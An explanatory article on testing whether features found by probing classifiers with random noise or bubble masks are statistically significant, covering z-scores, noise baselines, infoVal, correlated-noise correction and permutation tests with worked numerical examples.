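# Testing whether a feature found by probing a classifier's inputs is statistically significant

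## Probing a classifier with noise, and what a significance test asks

Input-space probing is a way to find which parts of an input matter to a classifier's output. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a recording, to one of several categories. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples and store it as a large set of numbers that people cannot read directly. To probe a classifier, a researcher feeds it many randomly perturbed inputs and relates the perturbations to the outputs. Each perturbed input and its output form a query. Probing produces a feature map, an array with one value for each input element, such as a pixel in an image. Each value measures how strongly that element is associated with the output across queries.

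Researchers usually draw the map in colour, and a few bright regions tend to stand out. These may be features the classifier relies on, but random perturbations leave bright spots even when they are unrelated to the output. Significance tests are meant to distinguish these chance spots from real associations, which is hard to do by eye.

### The procedure

Take a classifier with two outputs, coded $+1$ and $-1$. On each query the researcher draws a random number for every pixel, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, and adds these numbers to a base image or presents them alone. The classifier returns an output $y$, which the researcher records. After $N$ queries, the map value at pixel $j$ is

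$$c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the noise at pixel $j$ on query $i$. If extra brightness at the pixel tends to go with the output $+1$, the products lean positive and $c_j$ comes out above zero. If it tends to go with $-1$, $c_j$ comes out below zero. For an irrelevant pixel the positive and negative products nearly cancel, though hardly ever exactly. When the two outputs are equally frequent, $c_j$ is half the difference between the average noise on the $+1$ queries and the average noise on the $-1$ queries, so in practice one can average the noise separately for each output and subtract. With more than two categories, researchers often compute one average per category and display each as its own map.

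The perturbation can also hide parts of an image. Here the researcher multiplies the image by a mask $m$ whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), with small windows at random positions. These masks go by the name of bubbles. Mask values are never negative, so their average is above zero even at a pixel that makes no difference, and the formula has to allow for this. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, define the bubbles map as

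$$B_j = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} m_{ij}}{\sum_{i} m_{ij}},$$

the total visibility of pixel $j$ over the queries with a correct answer, divided by its total visibility over all queries. If every mask value is either 0 or 1, $B_j$ is simply the share of correct answers among the queries that left pixel $j$ visible. A pixel whose visibility makes no difference has a value near $p$, the overall share of correct answers. To put the mask version in the same form as the noise version, code correct answers as $+1$ and wrong ones as $-1$, and subtract from each mask value the pixel's average visibility $\bar m_j$:

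$$c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(m_{ij}-\bar m_j) = 2\,\bar m_j\,(B_j - p).$$

Zero then has the same meaning as before.

### From human observers to neural networks

The noise version comes from the study of human perception. According to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Ahumada and his co-workers first devised it for a problem in hearing, but vision scientists took it up far more widely after Ahumada applied it to vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two line segments are aligned. An observer looks at faint patterns in noise and gives one of two answers. The classification image is the difference between the average noise fields for the two answers. Murray's review *Classification images* (2011) lists statistical tests among the main developments of the preceding fifteen years.

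If an observer is linear, its classification image fully describes it, apart from the strength of its internal noise. A linear observer multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, sums the results, adds some internal noise and compares the total with a criterion. Murray and Gold call the array of weights the template, and they note that the expected classification image is proportional to it. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because they are not linear.

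Gosselin and Schyns introduced the bubbles method in 2001, in experiments on face recognition. It needs only responses from its subject, so it also works with animals. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, rats learned to lick a left or right sensor to report which of two objects they saw, and then viewed the objects through an opaque mask with circular openings.

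A bubbles map and a classification image show different things. Murray and Gold prove that, for an unbiased linear observer, the bubbles map recovers the template multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images, and blurred twice by the shape of the bubble. Blurring aside, a pixel with a large weight therefore does not appear in the bubbles map if both images have the same value there. Gosselin and Schyns had already distinguished the "represented" information that a classification image recovers from the "available" information that the stimulus contains. Bubbles, they said, recover "potent" information, which is roughly the overlap of the two. Murray and Gold's proof makes the overlap exact for linear observers, but they doubt that it holds for others. Their counterexample is a vernier task in which one line never moves. That line alone carries no information about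 the right answer, but it helps the observer judge where the other line is, so it would show up as potent without being available. They conclude that noise is generally preferable to bubbles.

In *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues put a trained classifier in the observer's place. They perturb the training samples, or artificial samples if the training set is unavailable, with either additive noise or bubbles. They tested the method on a convolutional neural network (which slides small filters across an image) for recognising handwritten digits, a support vector machine for telling speech from music, and a random forest (which pools the votes of many decision trees) for recognising sleep stages in neurophysiological recordings. The method produces two kinds of map. One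 shows discriminative information, the parts of the input with the most weight in the decision, and the other shows represented information, the features most typical of each category. The right-hand curves of an 8, for example, are typical of an 8 but do little to separate it from a 3. The researchers found the features easy to interpret in all three cases, and on convolutional networks the method matched existing techniques in quantitative comparisons.

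The group later applied the method to voices in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024). They recorded 22 women reading aloud before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep, and trained a separate classifier for each woman to tell her rested recordings from her sleep-deprived ones. The maps they made by probing the classifiers with thousands of noisy inputs differed strikingly between speakers. Some classifiers associated sleep loss with weaker modulation of the voice at the rhythm of speech (a flatter delivery), and others associated it with stronger modulation.

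An early application to neural networks shows why the maps are appealing and why they are hard to judge by eye. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then gave it one million images of pure noise, most of which it classified as 8, and averaged the images assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked recognisably like those digits, and 10,000 noise images were enough for the shapes to begin to emerge.

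To measure how much information the maps held, Borji and Lin used them as templates, assigning each test digit to the map with which it had the largest dot product (the sum of pixel-by-pixel products). This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, against 10% by chance. Maps obtained the same way from logistic regression, a linear classifier, did not look like digits at all, yet they classified 47.6% correctly. A map's resemblance to a digit is evidently a poor guide to how much information it holds.

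Pure noise is also an unusual input for a classifier. When Borji and Lin fed a million structured noise images to ResNet152, a large network trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, the network assigned none of them to 564 of the categories, which left no images to average for those categories. One remedy is to add the noise to a base image on which the classifier is nearly undecided. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* used a blend of an average female and an average male face, which the network classified as female with a probability of 54%, so small perturbations could tip the output either way.

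Borji and Lin also ran a test with a known answer. They added an x-shaped patch, three pixels by three, to the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The network learned to associate the patch with ones, and on a test set in which every zero had the patch, it classified them all as ones. Its maps showed strong activation where the patch had been. This is reassuring, but a researcher who didn't already know where the patch was would have to decide which of the bright spots in the maps marked real features.

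### Three questions about a coloured map

Someone who looks at such a map may want to know three things, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether the association between a pixel and the output is more than sampling noise, that is, whether the pixel would still stand out if the researcher drew another set of perturbations. The answer depends on the number of queries and the randomness of the noise, and the researcher can use a significance test to find it.

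Another question is whether the association comes from what the classifier learned. A network with random weights is also a fixed function of its input pixels, and some pixels will affect its output more than others. With enough queries, it can produce a significant map without having learned anything, so researchers also need maps from untrained classifiers for comparison.

This kind of map may not show how the classifier decides, which is usually what people care about most. Suppose one classifier adds up the brightness of 16 pixels, while another labels each of the 16 bright or dark and goes with the majority. On average, each produces a map with one value at all 16 pixels and zero elsewhere. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and ties broken at random, that value is about 0.20 for the summing classifier and 0.16 for the majority classifier. But a summing classifier that answers at random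 on about 21% of queries has the same expected map as the majority classifier. No number of queries will distinguish those two by this kind of map, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from interventions on the classifier or its inputs.

### Testing a single pixel

Sampling noise, the first of these, is easiest to follow in an example simple enough to calculate. The input has 784 pixels, as many as an MNIST digit, and on every query each pixel takes an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear classifier gives weight 1 to each of the 16 pixels in a small patch and weight 0 to the other 768. It returns $+1$ if the weighted sum is positive and $-1$ otherwise. A researcher who doesn't know how the classifier works runs 1,000 queries and computes $c_j$ for every pixel.

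A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what it would mean for there to be no effect. For pixel $j$ the null hypothesis is that the output is unrelated to the noise at that pixel. The researcher then needs a test statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to be larger if the null hypothesis is false. The map value will do once it is on a standard scale. Under the null hypothesis each product $y\,x_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1, because $y^2$ is always 1. The average of $N$ such products has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for 1,000 queries is about 0.032. Dividing by it gives the z-score,

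$$z_j = \frac{c_j - 0}{1/\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}\,c_j .$$

For the 768 irrelevant pixels this z-score follows the standard normal distribution exactly.

The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In a one-sided test, which looks only for positive associations, a z-score of 2 has a p-value of about 0.023. A common convention is to call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, which in this test means a z-score above 1.645. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and the example will show how much the two can differ.

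How large a z-score should a patch pixel have? Write $w$ for the list of weights and $\lVert w\rVert$ for its length, the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is $\sqrt{16}=4$. The scaled sum $u = (w\cdot x)/\lVert w\rVert$ is a standard normal variable, and the output $y$ is its sign. The noise at pixel $j$ splits into a part that moves with $u$ and a remainder $r_j$ that is independent of it:

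$$x_j = \frac{w_j}{\lVert w\rVert}\,u + r_j .$$

Multiply by $y$ and take the expected value. The remainder contributes nothing, since it has mean zero and is independent of the output. In the other part, $u$ times its own sign is $|u|$, and the expected absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Hence

$$E[z_j] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w_j}{\lVert w\rVert}\;\sqrt{N} \approx 0.80 \times \frac{1}{4} \times 31.6 \approx 6.3 .$$

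The observed z-scores of the patch pixels scatter around 6.3 with a standard deviation of just under 1, so all 16 will almost certainly clear the threshold. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and here the power is close to 100% for each patch pixel. With only 100 queries, the expected z-score falls to 2.0 and the power to about 64%, so the map would miss five or six of the 16 pixels.

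Power also depends on how widely the classifier spreads its weights. If all 784 pixels had equal weight, $\lVert w\rVert$ would be 28, and 1,000 queries would give each pixel an expected z-score of only 0.9. Fewer than a quarter of the pixels would pass, although all of them affect the output, so a pixel that fails the test may still matter. Raising the expected z-score to 6.3 would take 49,000 queries.

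The opposite error is a false positive, a pixel that passes although the null hypothesis is true for it. A 5% threshold passes 5% of such pixels by design, so about 38 of the 768 irrelevant pixels in the example will pass, give or take a dozen, scattered over the image at random. With the 16 real ones, that makes about 54 significant pixels. About 70% of these are irrelevant, even though each has a p-value below 5%. More queries push the patch pixels further above the threshold but do not reduce the false positives, because the irrelevant pixels keep the same distribution of z-scores. About 38 of them would still pass after a million queries. To reduce the false positives, the researcher needs a threshold that accounts for the number of pixels tested.

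All of these figures depend on knowing how the z-scores behave under the null hypothesis. That is easy in the example because the pixels are independent, but the elements of real maps seldom are, as the voice study illustrates. Thoret and colleagues checked the consistency of their maps by fitting 50 classifiers on different random splits of the recordings and correlating the resulting maps in pairs. The average correlation was 0.91 for individual speakers but only 0.20 for classifiers fitted to all the speakers together, yet all but 28 of the 1,225 pairs in the latter case were statistically significant. The reported test treats the roughly 22,500 elements of a map as independent, which makes a correlation of just 0.013 significant at the 5% level. But the noise varied along far fewer components, so the elements were correlated with one another, and two unrelated maps could easily reach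 0.013 by chance. Thoret and colleagues sensibly relied on the size of the correlation and declined to interpret the map for the whole group.

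## Noise baselines for a feature map

To convert a map value to a z-score, a researcher needs a noise baseline, which is the distribution of maps expected when the outputs are unrelated to the perturbations. The baseline shows how much the value would vary by chance. A researcher can calculate the baseline from the design of the noise, simulate it with random outputs, or measure it in a part of the image that holds no signal.

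### Calculating the baseline

Take the map as a difference of class means, the average noise on the $+1$ queries minus the average on the $-1$ queries. Suppose there are $N_1$ queries of the first kind and $N_0$ of the second, and the noise is independent from query to query with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $N_1$ values has variance $\sigma^2/N_1$, the other average has variance $\sigma^2/N_0$, and the variance of their difference is the sum:

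$$\mathrm{Var}(d_j)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_0}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 500 queries for each label the classifier returns, the null standard deviation is 0.063. If the classifier returns $+1$ for only 50 of the 1,000 queries, the standard deviation is 0.145, about 2.3 times as large. Nearly all of that variance comes from the mean of those 50 queries.

Pure noise in an unbalanced map can look like a finding. In the balanced 784-pixel example, the difference of class means at a patch pixel is about 0.40. The brightest of 784 pixels of pure noise typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.20 in a balanced map but 0.46 in the unbalanced one. On a shared colour scale, the brightest noise pixel in the unbalanced map would look brighter than the real patch in the balanced one. Often the maps don't share a scale. Dotsch (2026) warns in *Reverse-Correlation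 Image-Classification Toolbox*, the manual for a software package that computes classification images, that the default setting scales each map separately, so people cannot compare maps by eye. A faint noise map then looks as vivid as a strong one.

Unbalanced outputs are common. When Borji and Lin tested their structured noise images on networks other than ResNet152, two of them, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, each put every image into a single category, which leaves no second average to subtract. People's response rates also vary. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (Salge, Pollmann and Reeder, 2020) cites an experiment in which 16 people looked for faces in pure noise, and their individual rates of reporting one ranged from nearly 8% to more than 50% of trials. For the same number of trials, the map of someone at 8% has a null standard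 deviation about 1.8 times that of someone at 50%.

Unbalanced outputs reduce the power of a test based on the average product $c_j$, but this is easy to miss because the null standard deviation stays at $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose the summing classifier has a stricter criterion and returns $+1$ on 5% of queries. After 1,000 queries, the expected z-score of a patch pixel is then 1.6, down from 6.3. If the researcher subtracts the average output from every $y$ before multiplying, which amounts to using the difference of class means, the expected z-score rises to 3.7. Only more queries, or a base image nearer the classifier's boundary, can recover the remaining power.

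High accuracy can cause the same imbalance when the researcher adds noise to real images from two categories. Within each category, the usual map subtracts the average noise for one output from the average noise for the other, then adds the results for the two categories. Its null variance therefore has four terms, one for each average. A classifier that gets 95% of 1,000 such queries right makes only 25 errors in each category, so the null standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.13 for a classifier at chance.

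The formula also needs the right $\sigma$. Software clips noise that would push pixel values past their limits, and this lowers the noise's standard deviation. Clipping Gaussian noise at one standard deviation either side of its mean reduces its standard deviation to 72% of the nominal value. Abbey, Lago and Eckstein (2021), in *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks*, avoided this by using noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels around a mean of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the limits were at least five standard deviations away. Where clipping is heavier, the researcher should compute $\sigma$ from the pixel values the classifier received. Smoothing also changes the baseline. Averaging each pixel of a map with its eight neighbours reduces the null standard deviation to a third if the noise is independent across pixels.

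### Simulating the baseline

A simulation can account for clipping and smoothing without a formula for either. The researcher keeps the perturbations as the classifier received them, replaces each output with a random one, and computes a map with the same code used for the original, including any smoothing. Repeating this several thousand times gives a null mean and standard deviation for every pixel, and a null distribution for any summary of the map, such as its largest value.

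The random outputs must have the same response rate as the real ones. In the unbalanced example, each should be $+1$ with a probability of 5%. A researcher who flips a fair coin instead gets a null standard deviation of 0.063 where the right value is 0.145, and a nominal 5% test then passes about 24% of the pixels in a map of pure noise. (Reshuffling the observed outputs, as a permutation test does, preserves the rate automatically.)

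When there are several base images, the researcher should draw random outputs at the $+1$ rate observed for each base image, not at the overall rate. Suppose the classifier labels one base image $+1$ on 90% of queries and another on 10%, and clipping raises the average noise in the dark areas of each. The difference of class means will then show where the two images differ in brightness, even if the noise never changed an output. Random outputs drawn at the overall rate would not reproduce this pattern.

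### A score for the whole map

Social psychologists use a simulated baseline to decide whether a person's classification image contains any signal. Usually, a participant sees two versions of the same face, one with a noise pattern added and the other with the same pattern subtracted, and picks the one that looks more trustworthy, for example. The average of the chosen patterns is the classification image. Someone who presses keys at random also produces a classification image, and independent raters may see something in it. *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score called infoVal to replace the raters' judgement.

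The score uses the map's norm, its length when one treats the pixel values as the coordinates of a vector:

$$x=\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

Consistent choices select patterns that resemble one another, and these add up to a long vector. Random choices select patterns that largely cancel. To find out how long a vector random choices produce, the researcher simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same pairs of images, and records the norm of each map. These norms form the reference distribution, and the score is

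$$\text{infoVal}=\frac{x_{\text{obs}}-\operatorname{median}(x_{\text{sim}})}{1.4826\times\operatorname{MAD}(x_{\text{sim}})}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the simulated norms from their own median. The factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the distribution is close to normal. Brinkman and colleagues count a map as containing signal if its infoVal exceeds 1.96.

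Fair coin flips are the right null model for this task because a random chooser picks the added pattern half the time. A classifier that labels one image at a time may not split its labels evenly, so its reference distribution must use the observed response rate. The reference distribution must also use the same number of queries as the map. In the 784-pixel example, a pure-noise map from 500 queries would have an infoVal of about 16 if it were scored against a reference distribution for 1,000 queries.

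To check the false-positive rate, Brinkman and colleagues simulated participants who had to pick the brighter of two noise patterns in each of 1,000 trials and answered a set share of the trials at random. When all the answers were random, 4.8% of 1,000 maps scored above 1.96. In a second simulation, they varied the number of trials from 100 to 1,000 and the size of the area the participant judged, and the rate stayed between 3.0% and 5.4%.

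Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, pointed out that the code behind these figures added up absolute pixel values instead of computing the norm above. They also believed that it left out the factor 1.4826, which would have mattered much more. Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues (2020), including Brinkman, withdrew the second claim in an erratum because the programming language's function includes the factor by default. With the right norm, Schmitz and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 4.1%. The test detected the signal in every run when up to half the answers were random, in 97% of runs when 62.5% were random, and in 56% when 75% were random.

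InfoVal's test is one-sided because it counts only unusually long vectors as evidence. With a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.96 would therefore give a false-positive rate of 2.5%, rather than the 5% of a two-sided test. The simulated rates are higher than 2.5%, so the reference distribution presumably has a longer upper tail than a normal one. It is safer to calculate the p-value directly, as the share of simulated norms at least as large as the observed one, than to convert it from the InfoVal score. With 10,000 simulations, a p-value near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Dotsch's package also lets the researcher repeat the simulation with a new random seed to see how much the score changes.

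In human data, InfoVal correlates with other measures of map quality. Brinkman and colleagues had 62 people in a laboratory and 89 online choose the more male or the more female face in 1,000 pairs. InfoVal accounted for 63% of the variance in how closely people's maps matched those they produced a few days later, and for 36% of the variance in how masculine or feminine other participants rated the maps. Only 68% of the laboratory participants and 54% of the online ones scored above 1.96, so even after 1,000 trials a large minority of maps could not be distinguished from random responding.

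Such a test is less informative for classifiers. A person may press keys at random, but a trained classifier's output is normally a fixed function of its input. If it gives both outputs on noise, its output depends on the noise in some way, so the null hypothesis of random responding is false before the test begins. A high infoVal then mainly indicates that the researcher ran enough queries for this dependence to show in the map.

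The score also describes the map as a whole, so it doesn't show where the signal is. In the balanced example, the expected infoVal after 1,000 queries is about 14 wherever the 16-pixel patch is. The score can also miss a signal confined to a few pixels. After 100 queries, about 10 of the 16 patch pixels pass the single-pixel test, but the expected infoVal is only 1.6 because the other 768 pixels contribute most of the norm. Tests on pixels or clusters of pixels can locate the signal, but they require choices about smoothing and thresholds.

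### Using a part of the image without signal

Researchers can also estimate the null standard deviation from the map itself, using the spread of values in a part of the image that cannot affect the output, such as the blank margin around a digit. These values come from the same queries and smoothing as the rest of the map, so the researcher does not need to model either. With 100 independent pixels, the estimate is accurate to about 7%.

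The baseline is valid only if the margin contains no signal. Borji and Lin planted their x-shaped patch in the top-left corner, where a researcher might well have taken a baseline. If the 16 patch pixels of the running example fall inside a 100-pixel baseline region, then after 1,000 queries the estimated standard deviation is about 2.5 times too large, and the expected z-score of the patch pixels drops from 6.3 to 2.1.

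Using the margin as a noise baseline is harder with neural networks, because few pixels have exactly no effect on their output. As the number of queries grows, sampling noise shrinks, but the small real effects of the margin pixels remain. Eventually those effects account for most of the spread in the margin. The comparison then distinguishes strong influence from weak influence, which may be useful, but it no longer tests the feature against chance.

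The noise in the margin must also have the same variance as the noise elsewhere. The background of an MNIST digit is black, the lowest possible value, so clipping removes the negative half of any noise added there. This reduces the standard deviation to 58% of its value at a mid-grey pixel. If the researcher takes the baseline from the margin, about 17% of irrelevant mid-grey pixels will pass a nominal 5% test. (Comparing the centre of an image with its edge can also serve as a control on a claimed strategy, which is a different use from measuring noise.)

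### Correlated noise

So far the noise has been independent between pixels. Researchers often prefer smoother noise, which looks more like a natural image but is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the noise at two pixels has variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a classifier uses only the first pixel, returning $+1$ when its noise is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The expected map value at the first pixel is 0.80. The second pixel tends to be bright when the first is, so its expected map value is half as large, 0.40. After 1,000 queries, the second pixel's expected z-score is nearly 13, although the classifier does not use that pixel.

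A better baseline won't remove the significant result at the second pixel. The null standard deviation there is still $1/\sqrt N$, and the test is right to reject the null hypothesis because the output is associated with the noise at that pixel. The association is indirect, and more queries only make it more significant.

The repair uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the noise, a table of the covariances between all pairs of pixels. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and Gaussian noise, the expected map is proportional to $\Sigma w$, the weights blurred by the correlations. Multiplying the map by the inverse matrix undoes the blur. For the two pixels,

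$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.80\\0.40\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.33&-0.67\\-0.67&1.33\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.80\\0.40\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.80\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second pixel's value is now zero, as it should be. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, a map corrected this way is an unbiased estimate of the template if the observer is linear, but may be distorted if not.

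The correction increases the map's variance. Under the null hypothesis, the covariance matrix is $\Sigma/N$ before the correction and $\Sigma^{-1}/N$ after it. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance at each pixel rises by a third, and the expected z-score of the first pixel falls from 25 to 22. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is more than five times as large, and at 0.99 it is 50 times as large, because the data contain little information about which of two pixels matters when they nearly always change together.

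With whole images, the problem is worst in fine detail, because smooth noise has very little power there. Abbey and colleagues used noise whose power falls roughly with the cube of spatial frequency, about 800-fold between 0.1 and 1 cycle per millimetre. After the correction, the variance of the sampling error is about 800 times as high at 1 cycle per millimetre as at 0.1. They found the raw maps quite noisy, so they filtered out the highest frequencies and kept only a limited area of the map. A simulated baseline should include both steps.

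The researcher who designed the noise knows its covariance $\Sigma$ and should use it. Estimating $\Sigma$ from the queries turns the correction into ordinary least-squares regression of the outputs on the pixels, which Borji and Lin also give. The regression needs many more queries than pixels. With 784 pixels and 1,000 queries, estimating $\Sigma$ raises the null standard deviation by a factor of about 2.2, even if the noise is independent across pixels. With 10,000 queries, the increase is about 4%.

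### Bubbles near the border

Bubbles add another complication because random windows do not cover the image evenly. Suppose the researcher opens ten 7-by-7 windows in a 28-by-28 image on each query, centring each on a random pixel. A pixel in the middle is visible if any window is centred on one of the 49 pixels in the 7-by-7 block centred on it. For a corner pixel, only 16 pixels of that block lie inside the image. Over 1,000 queries, the middle pixel is visible about 476 times and the corner pixel about 186 times.

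If the classifier answers 75% of the queries correctly, $B_j$, the share of correct answers when a pixel is visible, varies around the overall share with a null standard deviation of 0.014 in the middle and 0.029 in the corner. The most extreme values in a pure-noise $B_j$ map therefore tend to be in the corners. The centred version, $c_j$, multiplies the deviation from the overall share by the pixel's average visibility, which makes its null standard deviation 22% smaller in the corner than in the middle. A baseline measured at the corners would hide real features in a $B_j$ map and raise the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test on a $c_j$ map to about 10%.

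One solution is to give each pixel its own null standard deviation, calculated from a formula or estimated by simulation with the actual masks. Another is to let the centres fall up to three pixels outside the image, so that every pixel is visible equally often.

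## Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

The simulated baseline replaces the classifier's outputs with random ones. A permutation test keeps the real outputs and changes only which perturbation each one belongs to, so the researcher doesn't have to model the response rate. In its simplest form, it tests one pixel or region that the researcher chose before looking at the map. (Recording the largest value of each reshuffled map extends the test to all pixels at once.)

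### The permutation test, step by step

Suppose the researcher has chosen the 16-pixel patch in advance and takes the average map value over it as the test statistic $T$.

1. Compute $T$ from the real data and call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Leave the perturbations in order and shuffle the list of outputs, so that each output lands on a random perturbation.
3. Recompute $T$ with the same code, including any smoothing.
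4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and call this number $k$.
6. Calculate the p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

After 1,000 queries, $T_{\text{obs}}$ is about 0.20. The shuffled values centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is about 25 standard deviations from zero. With 999 shuffles, $k$ will be 0 and $p$ will be 0.001. A single patch pixel is only 6.3 standard deviations from zero, because it lacks the averaging over 16 pixels that divides the noise in $T_{\text{obs}}$ by four.

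With unbalanced outputs, the average product $c_j$ normally has less power than the difference of class means, but in a permutation test the two give the same p-value. Permuting the outputs keeps the number of $+1$ outputs and the set of noise values fixed, so each statistic depends only on the total noise on the $+1$ queries.

The ones added to $k$ and $B$ count the real order as one of the possible orders. If the outputs are unrelated to the perturbations, $T_{\text{obs}}$ is as likely as any of the $B$ shuffled values to be the largest, so its probability of being the largest is $1/(B+1)$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using $k/B$ instead, as researchers often do in genetics, gives a nominal 5% test a false-positive rate of 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. Although the excess is small with 1,000 shuffles, $k/B$ can still be exactly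 zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. In the 784-pixel example, the expected number of irrelevant pixels with a p-value of zero is about 0.8 per map.

Phipson and Smyth think the mistake comes from treating the p-value as an unknown quantity to estimate, a habit they trace to the influence of the bootstrap. With the correct formula, the test is valid for any $B$, and a small $B$ only reduces power. Near 5%, a p-value from 999 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a borderline result needs more shuffles.

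### An exact case with eight queries

With very few queries, the researcher can list every arrangement instead of sampling them. If a classifier returns $+1$ on four of eight queries and $-1$ on the other four, there are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to assign the outputs to the queries. Suppose the noise at the pixel is 1.6, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, −0.1, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3, and the $+1$ outputs fall on 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.1, which total 3.3. Only one other arrangement has a total at least that large, the one that replaces −0.1 with 0.4 and totals 3.8. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. (The 70 arrangements include the observed one, so the p-value needs no correction for it.) The smallest possible p-value, which occurs when the $+1$ outputs fall on the four largest values, is 1/70, or 0.014, so no result from these eight queries can be significant at the 1% level.

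Bubbles make the test coarser. Suppose a pixel is visible on four of the eight queries and the classifier gets four right. The p-value is 1/70 if the pixel was visible for all four correct answers, but 17/70, or 24%, if it was visible for three of them. The same numbers appear in the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, in which a woman tried to pick out the four cups of eight that had the milk poured first. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that because Fisher randomised the order of the cups, the calculation is valid however the woman guesses.

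A researcher who probes a classifier with random noise controls the randomization, as Fisher did. The researcher can therefore hold the outputs fixed and draw fresh noise from the same distribution instead of shuffling. This removes the limit of 70 arrangements. Running more queries is usually simpler, since 20 queries with ten outputs of each kind have 184,756 arrangements. The limit matters more when the units are recording sessions or patients.

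### Reshuffling within each image

A permutation test assumes that the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable under the null hypothesis. This assumption seems to fail when the researcher adds noise to real images. The classifier labels a clear image of a 3 as a 3 on nearly every query, whatever the noise, so the outputs for that image are not interchangeable with those for an image of an 8.

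Under Hemerik and Goeman's argument, the researcher can shuffle outputs across images if the noise has the same distribution for every image, because the noise fields are then interchangeable. Clipping breaks this condition, as in the earlier example of two images that the classifier labels $+1$ on 90% and 10% of queries. With 500 queries for each image, the class means differ by about 0.32 at a pixel that is black in the first image and mid-grey in the second, even if the pixel's noise never affects the output. Shuffling across the two images gives a null standard deviation of 0.053, so this irrelevant pixel gets a z-score of about 6, close to that of a real patch pixel.

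The remedy is to shuffle outputs only among queries that used the same image. Each image then keeps its own response rate, and the shuffled maps contain the same false difference of 0.32 as the real one. The shuffle should also be restricted this way when the noise level or the placement of the windows varies with the image, or when the map averages whole noisy images rather than the noise alone. Brain-imaging researchers have a similar rule. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* permutes task labels only within a single scanner run, and *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) allows only shuffles that preserve the known dependence between observations.

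Shuffling within images also helps when the noise is the same everywhere. With the example's response rates of 90% and 10%, it reduces the null standard deviation by 40%, since differences between the images no longer count as noise. But it requires several queries per image, and an image that always gets the same output contributes nothing.

Some researchers save effort by applying one set of noise fields to every image. The outputs for one noise field then tend to agree across images, so they are not independent evidence. With ten images and perfect agreement, shuffling each image separately would make the null standard deviation about three times too small, and about 30% of irrelevant pixels would pass a nominal 5% test. The solution is to move all ten outputs together from one noise field to another, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls whole-block exchangeability.

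### A study with 1,000 reshufflings

In *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021) used a permutation baseline to find which spatial frequencies (levels of detail, from coarse to fine) people rely on to recognise a scene. Ninety students, 30 in each of three experiments, watched videos lasting a third of a second. Each video revealed random spatial frequencies of one photograph at random moments. The resulting map has one axis for spatial frequency and one for time.

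For each participant, the researchers subtracted the summed masks of incorrect trials from those of correct trials and smoothed the result to make a map. They then shuffled the participant's correct and incorrect answers 1,000 times, made a map from each shuffle, and used the mean and standard deviation of these maps to convert every element of the real map to a z-score. Correct recognition of rooms, such as kitchens and bathrooms, was associated with frequencies between 8 and 128 cycles per image during the first 242 milliseconds, with a peak z-score of 6.7, while the highest peak for outdoor scenes was 4.2.

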